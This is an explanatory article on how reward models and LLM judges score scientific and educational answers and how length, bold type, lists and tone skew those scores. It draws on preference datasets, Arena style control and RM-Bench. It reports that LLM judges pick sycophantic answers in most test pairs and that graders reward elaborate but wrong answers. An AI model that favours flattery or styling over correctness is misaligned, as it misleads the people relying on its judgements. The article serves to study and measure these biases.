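# Length, format and style biases in reward models that judge scientific and educational answers

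## What a reward model measures and what counts as a bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, called the reward or score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use the score in place of human judgement where asking a person would be too slow or expensive. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers train on preferences because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. The trained model then predicts people's preferences for answers that nobody has compared.

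The score can also rise or fall with features that have little to do with whether an answer is right or useful, such as its length or how much bold type it uses. Researchers call these effects biases. They are especially hard to identify in scientific and educational answers, partly because the people who chose between the answers often could not check them.

### From a choice to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of prompts, each with two answers and a label recording which answer a person chose. Labelling tools often also ask how strongly the person prefers that answer, and Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales of five or eight points for this. Developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" or "rejected" before training, so a mild preference for a tidier layout counts as much as a firm objection to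 a factual error. Meta used preference strength when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains had shrunk.

As Lambert points out, the answer a labeller chooses only has to seem better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Labellers also work under time pressure and from ambiguous instructions, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) they may favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong.

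To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that answer A's chance of winning against answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *r* gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

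where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, *e* to the power of −0.5 is about 0.61, and 1 divided by 1.61 is 0.62. The model predicts a 62% chance that a labeller will choose A.

The scores come from a language model with a new last layer. Where the original layer predicted the next word, the replacement converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training adjusts the network to lower the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

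$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss on this pair is 0.47 if the labeller chose A and 0.97 if the labeller chose B. The size of the gradient on the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so it is also larger if the labeller chose B (0.62 instead of 0.38). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The procedure does not depend on the subject, and *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) applies the same formula and loss to AI tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes in mathematics.

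The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would also give 62%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the comparisons allow scores to be shifted by a different amount for each prompt. A chemistry answer that scores 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a history answer that scores 0.7. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checks such as testing a reward model on new pairs, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute value.

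The 62% is the predicted chance that people like the original labellers would pick A, not the chance that A is correct. The loss has no term for why labellers picked an answer. If they prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the data happen to be long, a score that follows length will lower the loss, as will one that follows accuracy.

### What developers do with the score

In RLHF the score serves to train another language model, the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the usual objective:

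$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer the policy π generates, and the subtracted term measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, the model it started as. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same score without further training. A model writes N answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. Developers also filter training data this way. They generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers for each prompt, keep those that score best, and train a model on them as ordinary examples. In a worked example of Lambert's, with five prompts and four answers to each, keeping the best answer per prompt retains one from every prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall retains two answers to one prompt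 and none to another. Selecting across prompts relies on comparing scores for different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training does not determine how those scores compare.

The remaining use is grading, in which an evaluator gives the same prompts to two systems and counts how often each one produces the preferred answer. A biased score distorts the resulting ranking without changing the systems. In best-of-N, it affects only which of the model's existing answers is selected, but in policy training it changes what the model writes.

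### Reward models, LLM judges and rubric graders

Some automated graders are LLM judges rather than reward models. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives its grading instructions in the prompt, together with the answers. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat systems. Under these instructions, the judge should consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, avoid being influenced by length, and finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. Considering detail while ignoring length is awkward, because a more detailed answer needs more words.

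A rubric grader is an LLM judge that checks an answer against a list of criteria, usually written for that question, and adds up the points. Lambert's book includes a prompt that tells a language model to write such lists for biology, physics and chemistry questions, with 7 to 20 criteria each. An answer gains one to five points for each fact or reasoning step, depending on its importance, and loses one or two for each common pitfall. Conciseness is only an optional criterion, for questions where brevity is useful.

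The boundaries between reward models, LLM judges and rubric graders are not sharp. Some reward models are generative, meaning they write a critique and then a verdict, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts them with those that return only a number. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference model" for both reward models and LLM judges. The distinction still helps in finding the source of a bias. With a reward model, the obvious place to look is the preference data. An LLM judge's biases may come from its general training or the wording of its instructions, and with a rubric grader the criteria need checking too.

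### What counts as a bias

A bias is a change in score that a surface feature causes while the quality of the answer stays the same. A surface feature is something a program can count without understanding the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type. Verbosity bias is a higher score for a longer answer that is no better, and brevity bias is a higher score for a shorter one that is no better, or that is wrong or incomplete. Format bias is the effect of lists, headings, bold type or emojis on the score when the content does not change.

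The word "causes" rules out the obvious test, which would be to average the scores of long answers and of short answers and subtract. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain the trouble with an example about tone. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, the subtraction picks up the typos, and it can show a large effect of tone on a reward model that ignores tone altogether. They define the effect of a feature instead as

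$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

where *R* is the reward, *X* is the prompt, *Y*(1) is an answer with the feature and *Y*(0) is the same answer without it, identical in every other respect. A dataset normally holds only one of the two. Somebody has to write the missing twin, and a language model that does the job tends to tidy up grammar or tone along the way.

Length is hard to isolate even with careful rewriting. Wang and colleagues note the difficulty of producing a counterpart half as long. Once an editor has taken out the padding, every further cut removes a fact, a step or an example. Even a pair of answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues chose to illustrate verbosity differs in content. One answer describes the benefits of exercise in a single sentence, and the other is an inflated version. The inflated version is tiresome to read, but it also names jogging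 and cycling, gives a figure of 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training. Someone about to take up exercise might reasonably prefer it. Their example for lists isolates format much better because it presents the same three benefits in a sentence and as numbered points, though numbering can still help a reader who wants to find an item again.

Researchers also differ on what an unbiased grader would do. Wang and colleagues ask for invariance, meaning the score should stay the same when only an irrelevant feature such as length changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human preference as the benchmark, so a grader should favour the longer or more structured answer about as often as people do. Invariance seems right for exclamation marks but is risky in practice for length, because a developer who makes scores independent of length may also remove the credit a long answer earned for its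 additional content.

The human benchmark has a different weakness. Longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, as Lambert observes. A grader could therefore copy its labellers and still reward padding, which would be a bias under the definition above but not when measured against human preference. More preference data will not resolve this, because surface features carry some information about quality and, as Lamparth and colleagues argue, preference data alone cannot separate the spurious features from the relevant ones.

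### One science question, three answers

Take the question "Why does salt melt ice on a road?" A terse answer might read:

> Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts at temperatures at which it would otherwise stay frozen.

A formatted answer makes the same two claims:

> **Why salt melts ice**
>
> - **Lower freezing point:** Salt lowers the freezing point of water.
> - **Result:** Ice melts at temperatures at which it would otherwise stay frozen.

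A densely argued answer explains the mechanism:

> Water molecules constantly leave the ice for the thin film of liquid on its surface, and others return. At 0 °C the two flows balance. Dissolved salt dilutes the film, so fewer molecules return and the ice shrinks. Each mole of dissolved particles in a kilogram of water lowers the freezing point by about 1.9 °C, and a mole of common salt lowers it by about twice as much because it splits into two ions. Salt stops melting ice below about −21 °C.

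If a reward model gives the formatted answer 1.2 and the terse one 0.7, the difference is a clear case of format bias, because the content is the same and two short claims don't need a list. The case would be less clear for a laboratory procedure with eight steps, where numbered steps help a student keep their place.

A higher score for the dense answer is a different case, because that answer contains more information. Whether it is better depends on who asked. A ten-year-old would probably struggle to follow it, while for a chemistry student the terse answer lacks the explanation that an examiner wants. The prompt doesn't indicate who the reader is, but the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Because it is trained on the judgements of many labellers, it will tend to favour the length that suits them on average, and they may not resemble either the child or the student.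 In teaching, a hint that leaves the last step to the pupil is shorter than a full solution and may help the pupil more.

Some labellers also can't check whether an answer is correct. If −21 °C is changed to −12 °C, the dense answer reads just as well. A labeller who knows the chemistry will mark it down. One who doesn't, and who has a minute or two for the pair, has to judge by other signs, such as the precise figures, the confident tone, or the effort of reading it all. That labeller might choose the dense answer because it sounds expert or reject it because it is tiring to read, and in the data either label looks the same as a chemist's. Anyone who tries to measure the bias afterwards has the same problem. To show that a reward model scored an answer too highly for its length, a researcher has to know that the longer answer was no better. For a question like this one, that takes an expert,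 a trusted reference answer, or a pair of answers written to differ only in presentation.

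## How length and formatting enter preference data

A single preference label can't show whether length influenced the choice, but averages over many pairs are more informative. In the public datasets discussed below, chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones, and in most of the datasets they also contain more lists and bold type. This could be because labellers like padding or decoration, because they want the additional detail, or because the better of two models happens to write in a more elaborate style.

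### How large the skew is

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found only a small length gap between chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 conversation pairs. Chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of 1.7%, or about three words. The medians are 739 and 716.

The percentage probably understates the skew. The sample entries that Oprea and Bâra print are whole conversations, and the two versions of each differ only in the assistant's last reply. If the counts cover whole conversations, the shared turns add equally to both averages, so the 16-character difference is a smaller percentage than it would be for the last replies alone.

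Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in four other datasets and found much larger gaps:

| Dataset | Who chose | Mean words, chosen / rejected | Chosen longer by | With lists, chosen / rejected | With bold, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 19% | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |
| LMSYS-Arena | Humans | 192 / 160 | 20% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
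| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 36% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 13% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |

RLHFlow-Preference pools several open datasets, including HH-RLHF. LMSYS-Arena consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, has the widest gap in length, but part of that gap comes from its design. GPT-4 writes one answer in every pair and also judges the pair, so the figures depend on both how it writes and which answers it prefers.

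GPT-4 scored each answer in UltraFeedback separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score determined which answer was labelled as chosen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these separate scores explain why the dataset is less skewed. Their explanation fits the data on bold type better than the data on lists. Lists are 24% more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones in UltraFeedback, and 23% more common in LMSYS-Arena, where humans voted.

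### Four routes into the data

Some labellers take length as a sign of completeness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. These judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Shortness is easier to spot than a factual error. But an answer that is too short is also flawed, so the result doesn't show that every preference for length is a mistake.

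Other labellers prefer a longer answer for its content. Oprea and Bâra reproduce an HH-RLHF conversation with a user who feels better when drunk. In the rejected reply, which has 20 words, the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without alcohol. The chosen reply runs to 50 words because the assistant suggests that the user may be drinking to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness instead. A labeller could easily choose it for this advice without considering its length, but the pair still counts in the data as a win for the longer answer.

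Style can also enter the data when labellers ignore it, because stronger models often write longer and more formatted answers. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of comparisons, purely on accuracy. The strong model uses lists in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 30%, whether or not the answer is accurate. Lists then appear in 51% of the chosen answers (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%) and 39% of the rejected ones. This 12-point gap is wider than the one in the LMSYS-Arena votes.

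Leaderboard rankings don't clearly show how closely style and quality are related. Zhang and colleagues found that the top models on AlpacaEval use bold type and lists heavily, but these models may rank highly partly because the judge favors those formats.

The remaining route is through labels from an LLM judge. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers to a school trigonometry question: how long is the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon? Both answers correctly gave about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 first preferred the one with more formal notation, but it switched to the other when the researchers put parts of that answer in bold. A reward model trained on the second verdict would learn from a label determined by the bold type.

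Human labellers have different tastes, which partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a single LLM judge can apply the same preference to every pair. Its verdicts may also correlate only weakly with other measures of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Separating a model's style from its strength

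Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operators, who later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, rank the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Here each model has one strength, β, which applies to all its answers, and model A beats model B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added four style terms:

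$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_{\text{length}} z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_{\text{list}} z_{\text{list}} + \gamma_{\text{header}} z_{\text{header}} + \gamma_{\text{bold}} z_{\text{bold}}\big)$$

- β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, which determine their places on the leaderboard.
- *z*_length is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).
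- *z*_list, *z*_header and *z*_bold are the differences in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. LMSYS counts these from Markdown, the symbols that chat systems use to mark formatting.
- Each γ is a coefficient for how strongly votes follow that difference.

LMSYS computes every *z* from the relative difference between the two answers:

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

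where *f* is the number of tokens, lists, headings or bold passages. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, and the fraction is 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but the fraction is 0.33, because one is twice as long as the other. Normalising puts the features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. With the usual method, one unit is one standard deviation of the feature across all votes. A logistic regression then estimates all the strengths and coefficients together.

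The length coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, but model A's answer is one unit longer, the strengths cancel out and A's chance of winning is σ(0.249) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, up from 50% at equal length. One extra unit of lists, with length held equal, raises the chance only to 50.8%.

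When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. Leaving out the formatting terms changed the length coefficient much less, from 0.249 to 0.267.

The corrections moved several well-known models. The ranks below are for all prompts, and models can share a rank:

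| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both smaller versions of larger models, fell considerably in the rankings. On prompts that LMSYS classes as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank after the full correction and gained one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS described it as rising substantially.

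These ranks estimate how the models would fare if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. They don't show that voters were wrong to like GPT-4o mini. The regression partly accounts for strong models writing more, because β absorbs each model's average strength, but it can't separate padding from useful detail within a model's answers. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes the effect of better reasoning as well as the effect of length, so style control may penalise a model for writing out its steps.

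Style has continued to affect votes, at least in ordinary chat. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers LMArena votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Arena also used a language model to classify each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. When Arena added tone and emojis to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which suggests that the calm, factual tone usual in science puts an answer at a disadvantage with these voters. The prompt also matters. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, according to Arena.

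Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the site's Bradley-Terry ratings, and has published the code. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models with web search went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was the default on at least some of the other leaderboards. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to adjust for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons, and in these, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

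### How little biased data a reward model needs

Zhang and colleagues tested what graders do when only the format changes, which votes and datasets can't show. They took answers that contained bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone (an opening such as "Sure") and removed only that pattern, making 200 pairs for each. Their seventh pattern, length, appears only in the dataset counts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half. An unbiased grader would score about 50.

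| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 71 or 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
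| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 or 82 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

Two cells contain two values because the paper's summary does not match its breakdown of wins, ties and losses. The percentages measure how consistently a grader favours a pattern, not how strongly, so a reward model that gave every bold answer an extra hundredth of a point would score 100.

No people took this test, so the evidence on human preferences comes from the LMSYS-Arena votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the datasets that people and GPT-4 both prefer length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. They add that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. That last claim is shaky, because in the human votes both are also slightly more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones (0.73% against 0.62% for emojis, and 1.20% against 1.08% for links).

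FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model, shows how a small skew in preference data can grow in training. Its developers trained it on RLHFlow-Preference, where bold type appears in 2.4% of chosen answers and 1.7% of rejected ones. The trained model preferred the bold version in 95.5% of pairs. Emojis and exclamation marks are slightly more common among the dataset's rejected answers, and FsfairX marks both down. Other researchers retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, though not format bias, and called the result OffsetBias. It favours bold type less often than the original does, but it favours lists more often.

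Zhang and colleagues then deliberately added bias to the training data. They removed the pairs that contained the pattern under study from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. For the biased versions, they added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that pattern and always labelled the formatted answer as chosen.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
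|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from a separate experiment on one pattern. At 0.70%, the added data amounts to about 500 pairs at most. For lists, a fifth of that amount raised the share of pairs in which the reward model chose the list from about half to 71.5%.

So few pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting. Answers in an ordinary pair also differ in accuracy, tone and detail, so training spreads its influence over many features, while the added pairs all reinforce one. The bias was also easier to introduce in this experiment because the baseline data no longer contained any bold or bulleted answers, and so had no examples of one being rejected. In an ordinary dataset such examples would counteract the bias, and the added pairs might have less effect.

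The bias carried over to the answers that the reward models selected. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-N selection with a reward model that favoured both bold type and lists. As N grew from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

One remedy is to delete formatted answers from the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold type or lists, which made up 57% of the data. The resulting reward model was close to neutral on both formats, but its accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Deletion may also leave some of the preference in place. The baseline in the earlier experiment still chose bold type in 57.5% of 200 pairs, which is only just outside the range expected by chance.

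## How the biases are measured in reward models and LLM judges

The easiest way to test for a length bias is to collect many answers and check whether the longer ones score higher, which they often do. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between length and reward in reward models trained on open preference datasets.

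A correlation between score and length is weak evidence of length bias on its own. For example, a set of 100 answers might contain 50 correct ones averaging 300 words and 50 wrong ones averaging 200, with a standard deviation of 100 words within each group. A reward model that ignored length and gave every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would still show a correlation of 0.45 between score and length. The test can also miss a real bias. If the wrong answers in a dataset were longer, a reward model that favoured both accuracy and length might show no correlation.

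More informative tests deliberately change an answer's style. Some then check whether the grader still picks the correct answer, and others compare its choices with people's.

### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, illustrate the problem with a question about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly linked the thought experiment to quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly changed to "entanglement". Adding an empty closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

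One benchmark contains about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and a wrong answer. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt repeatedly, and the benchmark includes one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Every answer comes in three styles. The original is detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a short one.

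Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which an invented reward model scores the correct answer higher:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: short | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct: detailed | 90 | 72 | 50 |
| Correct: detailed, Markdown | 94 | 86 | 74 |

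- **Easy accuracy** averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style: (90 + 94 + 86) / 3 = 90%.
- **Normal accuracy** averages the diagonal, where the styles match: (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72%.
- **Hard accuracy** averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style: (40 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 40%.

A reward model that always chose the more elaborate style would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard ones. One that ignored style would score roughly the same on all three. The overall average doesn't show whether style affects a model's choices, because the invented model averages 67% and so would a model that scored 67% at every level. Some recent papers, including *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), still report only averages over the three levels.

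Real reward models are similar to the invented one. The last row comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who trained a reward model on the Skywork preference dataset and averaged the results of five training runs. The other rows are from the original benchmark.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
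| OffsetBias | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average of the nearly 40 models in the original test, but it scored below chance on hard pairs. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, as expected of a model that penalises length. The 2026 result is close to the 2024 results, although Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested a fix that raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14 points and lowered accuracy on easy pairs by the same amount.

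*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat higher hard accuracies for five reward models, from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. This may not be progress, because two of the five were also tested in the original benchmark and scored lower there. RM-Mistral-7B scored 34.9% in the original and 44.6% in the newer test, and InternLM2-7B scored 45.1% and 58.3%. The difference probably lies in the evaluation. The original averages the four subjects equally, while the newer paper's formula averages over all pairs.

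The same five models did much worse on a set of Arena votes in which voters preferred the less elaborately styled answer. Their accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 50.7% and averaged 33%. However, selecting votes this way probably captures more than the usual share of careless or idiosyncratic choices, so even an unbiased grader might score poorly on them.

### What a low hard score means

Hard accuracy depends both on how much a reward model favours style and on how well it recognises errors. Suppose that an elaborate style adds 1.5 points to an answer's score, and that accuracy is the logistic function σ of the correct answer's lead in score. In a subject where the correct answer leads by 2.9 points when the styles are equal, accuracy falls from σ(2.9) = 95% to σ(1.4) = 80% when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In a subject where the lead is only 0.4 points, accuracy falls from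 60% to 25%. The style bias is equally strong in both subjects, but it changes the outcome of more comparisons in the second.

This may explain why mathematics and code produced the worst results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.4% on hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety prompts, where one answer refuses and the other does not. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so the separate correctness score did little to identify wrong answers.

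The three styles also differ in content. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the short answers must leave most of it out. A short correct answer then competes with a long answer that contains an error but also many additional true statements. RM-Bench counts the correct answer as better in every cell, which is sensible for science. But a low hard score is not purely verbosity bias as defined earlier, because the content is not held fixed. Even the normal pairs are not fully matched, since the wrong detailed answers in chat are about 16% longer than the correct ones. In code, the short answers are about 80% as long as the detailed ones, so the contrast in length is much weaker.

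Liu and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench predicts how well policies perform after training with these reward models. They used four reward models trained on different datasets. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tests, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, the higher correlation could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

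RM-Bench is also limited because it never makes one style more suitable than another. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle differing preferences, using 4,388 answers in controlled styles. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs. On reasoning questions, the best model that outputs a single score reached 66%.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features separately: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers using a method from Reber and colleagues. GPT-4o rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair, and the original is not used. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, any incidental tidying of grammar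 or tone should affect both and largely cancel out.

They computed two rates for each feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here *m* is 1 if the grader prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and *h* is defined the same way for the majority vote of three human annotators. Skew is how often the grader picks the altered version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people about the same pair. A grader can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on many pairs, for example if both pick the longer answer a third of the time but in different pairs.

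The test covered four reward models trained on the Skywork data. On average, they scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. If the models' scores on the jargon pairs had been unrelated to people's preferences, the two would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They disagreed on more than 50%, so the scores did not predict which jargon-heavy answers people would prefer.

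The measured size of the structure bias depends on the benchmark. Judged by invariance, it is the largest of the five biases, because the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. But people preferred that version about as often and disagreed with the models on only 12.6% of pairs, so the models show little bias relative to human preference.

On the same test, three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

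The human benchmark is weakest for length. The paper scores annotator agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement on length was 71.9%, the lowest of the five, which implies that the annotators were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous on one pair in four, although these annotators could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The human choice on any single pair is therefore unreliable, but the overall preference for shorter answers is better evidence because random errors matter less in an average.

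The vagueness test is the most relevant to scientific answers because it uses research questions about language processing. Human agreement was highest on this test (85.7%), though the annotators were the researchers themselves. The reward models disagreed with them on more than half the pairs. Layout, as well as vagueness, may explain this disagreement. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is arranged under eight labelled points. A reward model biased towards structure could choose the vague one for that reason.

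### From training data to scores, and an attempted repair

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. The structured answer was labelled as preferred in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. Yet people rejected jargon in most of the controlled pairs. This may be because jargon in ordinary data often comes with real expertise, while adding it to a finished answer brings only the terminology.

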